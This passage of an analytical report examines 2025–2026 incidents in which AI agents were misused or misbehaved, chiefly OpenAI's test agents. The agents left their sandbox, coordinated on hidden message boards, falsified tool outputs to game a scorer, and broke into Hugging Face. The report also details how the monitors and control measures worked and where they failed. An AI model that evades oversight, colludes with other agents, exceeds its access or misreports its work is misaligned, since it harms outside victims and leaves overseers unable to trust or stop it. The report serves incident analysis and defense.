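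According to Graham, this happened within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The investigation took another ten days. During that time, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations. The attackers got into a handful of their roughly 30 targets.

Two weeks would be quick for many espionage cases, but the agent worked faster. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to take data from a database. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the victims had noticed the attacks on their own.

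Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group partly from patterns of activity on the accounts. According to Graham, the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese national holidays. The network they used to reach Claude and their choice of targets also supported the attribution. A victim who saw only the agent's commands might not have noticed the lunch breaks, because an agent can keep working while its operator is away.

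### Objections to Anthropic's account

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some security researchers called Anthropic's report made up or accused the company of exaggerating. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, notes a more specific complaint, that AI's actual role was unclear.

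The critics' concerns about the evidence were reasonable. Anthropic's report contains no internet addresses, file signatures or transcripts that an outsider could check, although Graham testified that the company shared technical indicators with partners. The report also doesn't show how Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The figure could be very different depending on whether it measures tasks, commands or hours.

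These objections concern how autonomous the agents were more than whether someone misused the accounts. Anthropic also volunteered facts that made the attack less impressive, including that Claude fabricated results and that the attackers relied on ordinary open-source tools. MITRE has since added the campaign to its widely used catalog of attackers and their methods, but its entry follows Anthropic's description. Independent confirmation would have to come from the victims, whom Anthropic did not name.

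Anthropic disclosed more the next year. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes technical indicators for several campaigns and reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the 2025 group's operating method. These are still one company's findings about its own customers.

### Where a provider loses sight of the attacker

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse that its investigators and automated safeguards had found. The figure doesn't show how many accounts the safeguards missed.

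Attacks are easier to miss when the work is spread over many accounts. If a classifier judges each conversation separately, a network scan in one account and a password check in another may both pass as routine security work. The provider has to link the accounts, for instance through shared addresses or matching hours of activity, before the pattern looks malicious. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic began developing methods for investigating such distributed operations.

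When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the provider's records attribute the attack to the key's legitimate owner. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic eventually found both operations. A key's owner may also notice the misuse if the bill rises or the log shows requests that no employee made.

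When attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the provider has nothing to examine. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the Hermes Agent harness and a model from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. Unit 42 could identify them because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files.

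The developer of a closed model would be equally unable to see an agent running on stolen weights, so a trap on the victim's side might offer the only clue. If the trap identified a closed model but none of the companies hosting that model could find matching requests, the weights might have been stolen. The agent might also have given a false name, or used a stolen key that hid its requests among a customer's own. The agent's writing could help to check the name, though writing alone identified the right model only about half the time.

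## OpenAI's research network, April to July 2026: agents missed by their own operator

OpenAI had few of these problems in the spring and summer of 2026. The agents were its own models running on its own computers, and it kept transcripts that included their written reasoning. The agents nevertheless spent weeks exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and in July hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI recognized its probable involvement on July 20.

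According to the timeline in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, staff saw parts of the problem three times before the attack. The agents carried on after the first two sightings and returned within three days of the third.

### One server for many isolated agents

OpenAI was training some of the agents and testing others. Each worked in its own container, with tools such as a shell and a browser. Some had no internet access, and others could open web pages through a filtered service. To let agents install software without going online, OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. Many agents shared a login that also let them write files to it, so an agent in one container could leave a file that an agent in another would find.

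The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to get a secret string called the flag. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. There were 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

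The most active model was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't plan to release. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

### Signals and responses from April 20 to July 20

The first known stray file dates from April 20. OpenAI doesn't describe what it contained and starts its account on May 8, when an agent in training needed documents it couldn't open without internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. On May 12, another agent was missing a file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents that found such notes the next day began to add their own, and the server became a message board. The agents could do this without hacking because the shared login allowed it.

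On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom it told. Also on May 26, agents with filtered web access used login tokens they had found online to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the later attack.

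On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses or services to see which ones answer. The responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run. They also saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

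The agents' traffic eventually overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new server that blocked the known flaw. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than two days after the new server had gone into service, agents were on the internet again.

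According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance when they dealt with the takeover, although the June 27 responders had known about it. The repair therefore removed a flaw without anyone asking why agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages. By the afternoon of July 8, agents had started a new board on the new server. They wrote their messages in folder names instead of files, so a check for stray files would have missed them.

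Agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and on July 13 they also took over the new Artifactory server. OpenAI reports no alert about either intrusion. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual requests associated with Artifactory, and this alert led OpenAI to recognize the problem. The requests came from agents in later test runs that had moved into OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them with keys left over from the earlier activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

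On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which was already investigating the same attack. Without the second episode, OpenAI would have had no alert of its own to follow up, and might have learned of the link only through Hugging Face's investigation.

### Dwell time depends on where the count starts

| Start of the count | End | Time | What it measures |
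|---|---|---|---|
| First stray file, April 20 | July 20 | 91 days | Agents writing files where OpenAI didn't expect them |
| First message, May 12 | July 20 | 69 days | Unapproved communication between agents |
| First internet access, May 26 | July 20 | 55 days | Agents outside the network's limits, apart from a short break in July |
| Administrator rights, June 26 | July 5 | 9 days | The first takeover of Artifactory |
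| Return to the internet, July 8 | July 20 | 12 days | The episode that led to the attack |
| First data from Hugging Face, July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | The break-in at an outside company |

Dwell time ends when someone able to stop the activity recognizes it, so the full 55 days don't measure how well the agents hid. A team inside OpenAI saw the internet access at about the time it began. If that team could have stopped it, the dwell time was close to zero. If only the on-call responders could, it was 32 days, because on June 27 they knew which run was responsible and how it was using the server. The other 23 days passed after the responders had seen the activity.

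The 12-day count is a better measure for the attack, but the attack was much faster. The agents were reading data from Hugging Face's servers about 77 hours after they returned to the internet, so OpenAI would have had to notice and stop them within roughly three days to prevent the break-in.

### Why the agents kept running

For each missed chance, OpenAI had no signal, had a signal that nobody read, or had one that somebody read and misjudged. "Unread" in the table means that OpenAI describes no response at the time.

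| Date | Chance to notice | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | First stray file | Unread |
| May 8 | Failed attempt to get out during training | Unread |
| May 12–13 | First messages between agents | Unread |
| May 26 | Internet access and message board, seen by an internal team | Read but misjudged |
| May 26 | Writing to Hugging Face with other people's tokens | Unread |
| June 26 | Two new administrator accounts | Unread until July 5 |
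| June 27 | Port-sweep alert | Read but misjudged |
| July 5 | Outage and takeover of Artifactory | Takeover recognized, message board misjudged |
| July 8 | Internet access after the repair | Unread |
| July 9 | An agent's attempt to reach the internet, which a network control blocked | Unread |
| July 8–13 | Tens of thousands of messages on the new board | Unread |
| July 13 | Second takeover of Artifactory | Unread |
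| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Read but misjudged |

Each of the 13 chances had a signal, partly because OpenAI built its timeline from records. An event that left no record couldn't appear in it. OpenAI says only that the April 20 file is the earliest confirmed one.

Some of the unread signals, such as a stray file on a server where agents are allowed to write files or a single blocked connection, were too weak to justify an investigation. Two unauthorized administrator accounts were a much stronger signal, and a routine check of the account list against the list of approved administrators would have found them.

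OpenAI doesn't say why nothing followed the May 26 sighting. The team may have understood what it saw but failed to pass it on. OpenAI's misreading of the July 17 signal was understandable. It contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data, and it seems not to have considered that the intruder might be one of its own agents.

June 27 is the most instructive case because the responders knew that the activity came from an agent and whose agent it was. Those are two of the four questions that Mittelsteadt and colleagues say a detector should answer. The responders misjudged whether the agent was within its bounds, probably because the run was a hacking test. Hacking agents normally scan networks, so only the choice of target showed that these agents had left their task. OpenAI now concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered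 an earlier response.

During the delay, OpenAI was still training the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were available, and training sometimes rewarded agents for using such shortcuts. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the training runs, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The more serious kind of unapproved communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply, but anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed this because that rate stayed about the same.

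### 1,200 agents on a message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened on the second board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

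From July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. Six hours after the first message, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of these agents were trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how this scorer worked. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

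The agents organized themselves. One of them sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the group information. After some agents posted under others' names, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so they could sign their messages. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it, although their reasoning showed they knew it was unethical and outside their task.

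The agents made little effort to hide any of this from people. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which a keyword search could have caught. Nearly all the messages started with the same two letters.

Reading transcripts at random would also have worked, but only once many agents were using the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 1,200 of them used the board, a random sample of 100 transcripts had a 99.8% chance of including at least one of them. When only 76 agents had posted, the chance was about a third. Transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, however, so a person would have needed a model's help to read 100 of them in time.

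### What the outside investigation left out

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the board's 1.2 million message entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not search OpenAI's systems or question the research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

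To check how complete the data were, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though some transcripts had gaps.

Wijk and colleagues could not read that much material in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the analysis, with about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. The researchers found errors in its work and acknowledge that it could have deliberately misled them, though they did not notice it doing so. The basic counts are probably sound because they come largely from searches for fixed patterns, but the explanations of why agents acted as they did depend more on the model's interpretation.

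OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave several subjects out of the investigation, including the training incidents in May, the events of July 19, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The investigation therefore supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved on the board, but OpenAI is the only source for who saw what on May 26 and June 27.

### Transcripts as evidence

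More than 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified tool outputs, so an agent's transcript can't prove what the agent did unless an independent record agrees with it.

The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they were targeting the automated scorer, never a human reader. The researchers can't rule out having missed subtler falsifications. But the preparations for a falsification were visible in the same transcripts, and the agents showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning.

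OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified outputs in transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Records kept outside the agent's container, such as those of a network gateway, are safer, but only while the agent can't reach the systems that keep them. On July 19, agents obtained the credentials of some of OpenAI's security sensors, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials.

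### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July.

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of only some of its models. According to OpenAI's August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring focused on models in use inside the company and on its frontier training runs, but didn't cover every run with tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the new monitoring system is mandatory in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools.

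The new system works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, a series of increasingly powerful models examines the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.
3. If a violation of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
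4. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the teams are expected to pause the run.

OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it monitors.

OpenAI's statement about July is plausible. The first data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 on July 10. By then the agents had been back on the internet for two days, and dozens of them were using the board. If the monitors had only a 5% chance of catching each of the first 76 agents, and those chances were independent, they would have caught at least one with a probability of:

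1 − 0.95^76 ≈ 98%

The chances would not really be independent, because most of the agents ran the same model and wrote similar things, but the calculation illustrates why a large group of agents is easier to detect than a single one. In April and May, when one agent at a time left a file or a note, the monitors would have had far fewer chances to catch one.

However, OpenAI's researchers already knew what the agents had done when they ran this test, and they say that hindsight improved their ability to find this kind of behavior. Their success is therefore weaker evidence about detecting a new kind of incident, as with the tests that Canale and Soulis's detector passed after corrections.

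OpenAI also doesn't give a false positive rate for its claim that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. That rate matters a great deal in a hacking test, because safeguards that look for hacking would presumably also flag an agent that did its assigned task honestly. A useful monitor has to distinguish an attack on the assigned program from an attack on Artifactory. OpenAI tried a more specific tool, a second model that reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. In preliminary tests on transcripts from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript, but OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it flagged.

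False alarms have also become more disruptive. If 20,000 agents are running and one in a thousand triggers a false alarm, staff must disprove each of the 20 alarms within half an hour or pause the runs.

The 30-minute rule may still be the most important change, because OpenAI already had an accurate alert on June 27 and let the run continue. Staff now need evidence that an alarm is false before they can ignore it. The rule would not help if they dismissed a port sweep during a hacking test as a false alarm because they considered it expected behavior.

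### If the reasoning becomes less visible

The July agents were an easy case for a monitor that reads agents' reasoning. OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent's reasoning about whether anyone was logging its thoughts.

Later models may be harder to monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests that instructed models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that was shown only their actions. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

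These findings make OpenAI's statement about the July agents less useful as a forecast, though they don't contradict it. A model that can control its reasoning when asked won't necessarily do so on its own, and the July agents mostly didn't try. But reasoning that leaves out important steps would weaken a monitor even if the omission wasn't deliberate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki conceded that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

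The first-stage detectors may help here, since they examine the model's internal activity and don't need written reasoning. It is unclear how well they would work alone, because the later stages still use the reasoning to check whether an alarm is real.

Training could also make the problem worse. OpenAI plans to discourage misaligned behavior more consistently during training, but if training penalizes agents for what their reasoning reveals, they may learn to reveal less. OpenAI's October post on its monitors has a section on avoiding that incentive.

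### The escape of September 20

On September 20, an OpenAI research model without normal internet access contacted an outside chatbot through a gap it found in the network's filtering while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

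This is better evidence than the retrospective test, because the monitors detected a new escape while it was happening. In July the equivalent delay was 12 days. But this is only one case, and the report would not have included an escape that the monitors missed. The case also shows that quick detection doesn't guarantee a quick stop. The July agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers, so two and a half hours could matter.

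OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and planned to resume only after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. It decided to start a new training run rather than continue training the model that had escaped. This was the second pause after the Hugging Face incident. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models while it secured its research network and extended its monitoring.

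### Controls up to November 2026

In late September, OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now. These are structured arguments from evidence, like those used in aviation.

The technical changes went further. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI tested them by having its strongest models try to break out. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These results suggest that OpenAI can't rely on isolation alone.

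Training offline also makes detection easier. In May, some runs had web access, so an agent on the internet was not suspicious in itself, and someone had to work out which connections the rules allowed. If no training run may go online, any contact with the internet is a violation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, says that a run stops automatically when monitoring detects such contact. For this signal, nobody has to make the kind of judgment that went wrong on June 27. This check does not detect agents that exchange messages inside the network, which is how the July attack began.

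To make stopping more reliable, OpenAI built a central system that tracks all the models running in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that models stop producing output at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. That doesn't include the time needed to notice an agent or decide what to do about it. The system also stops the models if the system itself fails, which addresses the kind of failure that happened in September.

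A central list of running models would also have helped with the cleanup in July. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down. On July 29, they found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic.

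## Hugging Face, July 2026: the intrusion as its victim saw it

Hugging Face's security team had the platform's records, but the company could not read the agents' reasoning and did not know that OpenAI was running a test. Anyone can upload a dataset to the platform, and servers called workers open it to prepare it for display.

At first, the break-in probably looked like an ordinary job in those records. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, a worker opened an uploaded dataset and returned some of its own passwords and keys along with the data. According to OpenAI, the agents first ran a command on a worker at 16:07 that day. By the end, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

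### What reached Hugging Face's own systems

Hugging Face learned the full scale only afterwards. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved logs from a server outside its network that the agents had taken over and used as a base. By comparing them with its own logs, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. These figures come from the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

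| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's network and building a command channel |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between servers |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The agents took 28% of their actions in the first two days, before any of them was inside Hugging Face. The company says they were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, in a passage that appears in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Even after the break-in, the agents ran many of their commands on the outside server, so the security team could see only what reached Hugging Face from that server.

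Hugging Face had little to notice on July 9 and 10. Agents searched its public datasets, and on July 10 one agent found the access tokens of 14 users in a dataset and confirmed that the tokens worked. Each check would have looked like a request from the token's owner. SANS, a security training organization, describes the early reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation.

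The team also had no reason to think it was dealing with about 700 agents rather than one. The number of agents makes some of the attack's wasted effort easier to understand. The security company HiddenLayer examined files the agents left behind and found the same login procedure written at least three times, as well as one exploit fired at six copies of a server within six minutes. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) lists several possible explanations for the repetition, including agents working in parallel and agents with limited memory.

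### Correlated alerts without a page

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) credits AI with detecting the intrusion. Signals came from several layers of monitoring, including runtime analysis, which tracks what programs do as they run, and a SIEM, which gathers logs from across a company and applies rules to them. A language model sorted the alerts to separate real signals from daily noise, and the correlation between those signals revealed the compromise.

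Correlation means grouping alerts that share something, such as a machine, a credential or a time. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers and three kinds of weak alert: a worker starts a shell, contacts an unfamiliar website, or has its credential used from a new address. If each happens harmlessly on 1% of workers in any hour, staff get 30 false alerts an hour. If the three are independent, all three will occur on the same worker in the same hour only about once every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A faulty software update could cause all three at once, but the combination is much stronger evidence than any one alert.

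According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the July 27 timeline shows that the system correlated the signals but underestimated their severity and did not alert the on-call staff, which delayed the response. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reads the timeline the same way and calls the problem "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". noze's summary instead says that the correlation was missing during the attack. The first reading fits better with the July 16 disclosure and with one of the repairs Hugging Face announced that day, which was to make a high-severity signal page a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

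So the claim of successful detection is true of the software but says little about dwell time. The July 16 disclosure doesn't say when the first alert came or when a person recognized the attack. The upper limit is about 58 hours, from the first stolen file to the last recorded action, which came after the team had cut off network access. The agents did most of the harm well before then:

| Time (UTC) | Hours since the first file | What the agents had reached |
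|---|---|---|
| July 11, 04:38 | 0 | Secrets from one worker |
| July 11, 16:07 | 11.5 | Ability to run commands on a worker |
| July 11, around midnight | 19 | Administrator-level access to a group of internal servers |
| July 13, 00:50 | 44 | Copies of private source code |

If the first command had triggered a page, the team would have had almost eight hours before the agents gained administrator-level access. The agents averaged 320 actions an hour that day, so they could still have done a lot in that time, but a person could have disconnected the workers before they gained that access.

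The agents also seem to have broken very little. An outage had exposed their first takeover of OpenAI's package server, but Hugging Face had no such failure to investigate. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hatagale reports that the agents issued every potentially destructive command to the cloud service as a dry run, which tests whether a command would work without carrying it out.

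SANS recommends planting fake credentials and fake servers, which would help with this problem of severity. No legitimate program has a reason to use a fake credential, so a single use is enough to justify paging someone, without correlating it with other events. The agents collected dozens of keys and tested several of them, so they might well have tried a planted one, although in the honeypot experiments an agent told what to look for could recognize many decoys.

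### Commands hidden in ordinary web traffic

An intruder needs a command channel, a route for sending orders to the machines it has taken over and getting results back. Security teams often look for such channels with reputation filters, which block websites with a record of abuse. The agents used no server of their own that could acquire such a record. One of their channels, which OpenAI describes, ran through Hugging Face itself:

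1. An agent put its commands into a file in a public Hugging Face dataset.
2. A script on each compromised worker fetched the file every five seconds.
3. The script ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the same dataset.
4. The agents read the results there, without connecting to the worker.

A reputation filter would not flag this traffic, because the workers' job is to read datasets from Hugging Face. The agents' main channel worked similarly but used a request-capture service, a site where developers inspect test messages from their programs. The agents created more than 100 single-use addresses on it and also used sites for sharing text and files. The messages had the same format on every service, so the agents could move to another when one route closed.

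A better check is whether a machine needs the service it is contacting. A dataset worker rarely needs a text-sharing site, even one with a good reputation. That check would not have stopped the channel through Hugging Face's own datasets, but the script's regular timing might have revealed it, because each worker requested the same small file every five seconds, or 720 times an hour.

Outsiders could have seen some of this too. During the incident, HiddenLayer's automated monitoring found two of the public repositories and cataloged 544 items that the agents had uploaded in less than nine hours. One item was a cloud credential that was still valid when it appeared. Hugging Face had also sent every file in the two repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. But HiddenLayer published its analysis on July 31, and does not suggest in it that anyone recognized the attack from these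 files while it was under way.

### Whether existing rules would have caught it

Elastic, which sells security software, argues that companies could detect much of such an attack with rules it already ships. It goes through the attack stage by stage and lists about fifty rules. Some look, for example, for a worker that starts a shell or a program that reads many stored secrets in quick succession. The agents did both, so some of these rules would probably have fired. Hugging Face's own monitoring did produce signals, which fits Elastic's argument.

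The claim is weakest for the beginning of the attack. Elastic's rules for the initial break-in mostly detect a worker starting an unexpected program, and the agents stole secrets for the first eleven and a half hours without making a worker do that. Elastic also lists rules to detect secrets being collected, but doesn't show that any of them would fire when a worker's normal software reads the file.

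Elastic compiled the list after Hugging Face had described the attack, so it chose rules to fit known behavior. It does not claim complete coverage, and it warns that agents built to evade the rules could do so. Its demonstration of how a language model would combine the alerts into a single account used mock data based on public reports.

The bigger omission is the number of false alarms. Elastic acknowledges that agents cause spikes in alerts and advises customers to tune the noisier rules, but it gives no counts. If each of fifty rules raised two false alarms a day, staff would have 100 a day to examine even when there was no attack. More rules would not have fixed Hugging Face's main problem, because the company already had a correlated signal and needed someone to act on it.

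Hatagale proposes a better test. A company would replay the recorded attack on an instrumented copy of its systems and record which action first triggers each rule. It would also run an ordinary data-processing job to see whether the same rules fire. At the pace of July 11, an hour's delay in detection amounts to about 320 actions. A replay would still favor rules written with this attack in mind, so the company would need to test other attacks to learn how well the rules generalize.

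### Reconstructing the attack with an open-weight model

Reading the logs by hand was impractical because, at one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to review 17,600 actions. Hugging Face instead used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It reports that this took hours instead of days.

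Hugging Face first tried hosted models, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable according to noze's summary of the timeline. An investigator has to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked those requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

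The refusals are understandable from a provider's position, since an attacker could easily pose as an investigator. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it does not treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards. Providers can also approve investigators in advance, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users after the incident.

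A plain search of the logs for strings shaped like passwords or access tokens missed most of the secrets that the company's investigation eventually identified. The agents had cut much of the stolen data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, which left no recognizable strings to find. But they had also left the key in their own logs. GLM-5.2 worked out the scheme and recovered the key, which raised the number of secrets found about fourfold.

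Hugging Face replaced credentials broadly, including those for systems the agents had not directly accessed. Replacing only the credentials found by the plain search would have left three quarters of the known stolen ones in use. The true number of stolen secrets may be higher, because the company could decipher most but not all of the agents' data.

This kind of decoding is easy to check because a wrong key generally produces gibberish. A model's judgment that some activity was only a decoy is harder to verify. A finding that something did not happen also calls for caution. Hugging Face concluded from network records that the agents had not copied its internal database in bulk, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs doesn't mean that no data was taken.

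SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compares the companies' first two disclosures and advises readers to treat them as marketing until someone corroborates them. That was sensible at the time, but HiddenLayer has since published evidence it collected itself. This evidence covers only part of one day and cannot prove on its own where the files came from. Much of Hugging Face's timeline also concerns the company's own mistakes, which would be unusual in marketing.

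### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

By July 16, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face was confident that an AI agent had carried out the attack. According to Elastic's summary, the responders noticed that the intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and searched for the names of hacking tests. The combination is more persuasive than any one sign, because faulty scripts also repeat actions and people also mistype commands.

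The test names showed what the intruder wanted but not who it was. ExploitGym is an academic benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and organizations other than OpenAI could run it. In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered whether the model was a hosted one that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight one without restrictions. In fact, a developer had turned off the safeguards on its own models for a test.

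The two companies made the connection on July 20, from three pieces of evidence:

- **Credentials.** While responding to the attack, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in files its agents had stored on an outside service.
- **A storage account.** The account that held those files had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **A hostname.** Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's internal package server in its evidence.

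The credentials alone would not have identified the intruder, because two intruders can steal or find the same key. The hostname is stronger evidence, since an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's own records therefore contained a direct clue to the operator. OpenAI doesn't say in its account when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone there recognized whose server it was.

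For at least four days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without being able to name a suspect. Schneier on Security argues that the same intrusion would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company.

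## Agent activity on outside websites found weeks or months later

Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it. Agents also used several other websites in the spring and summer of 2026, but the owners mistook the agents for spammers or ordinary attackers, or apparently didn't notice them. Many of their traces were public, and outside researchers recognized them months later.

### A message board on a dormant wiki

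From May 24 to July 2, 2026, AI agents used DSEwiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) counts about 18,000 posts, most on this wiki and the rest on similar sites.

The agents were answering timed questions that required looking things up on the web, usually five in a row with pauses between them. They used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. On June 20, one agent posted a trick for getting past OpenAI's network filter, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

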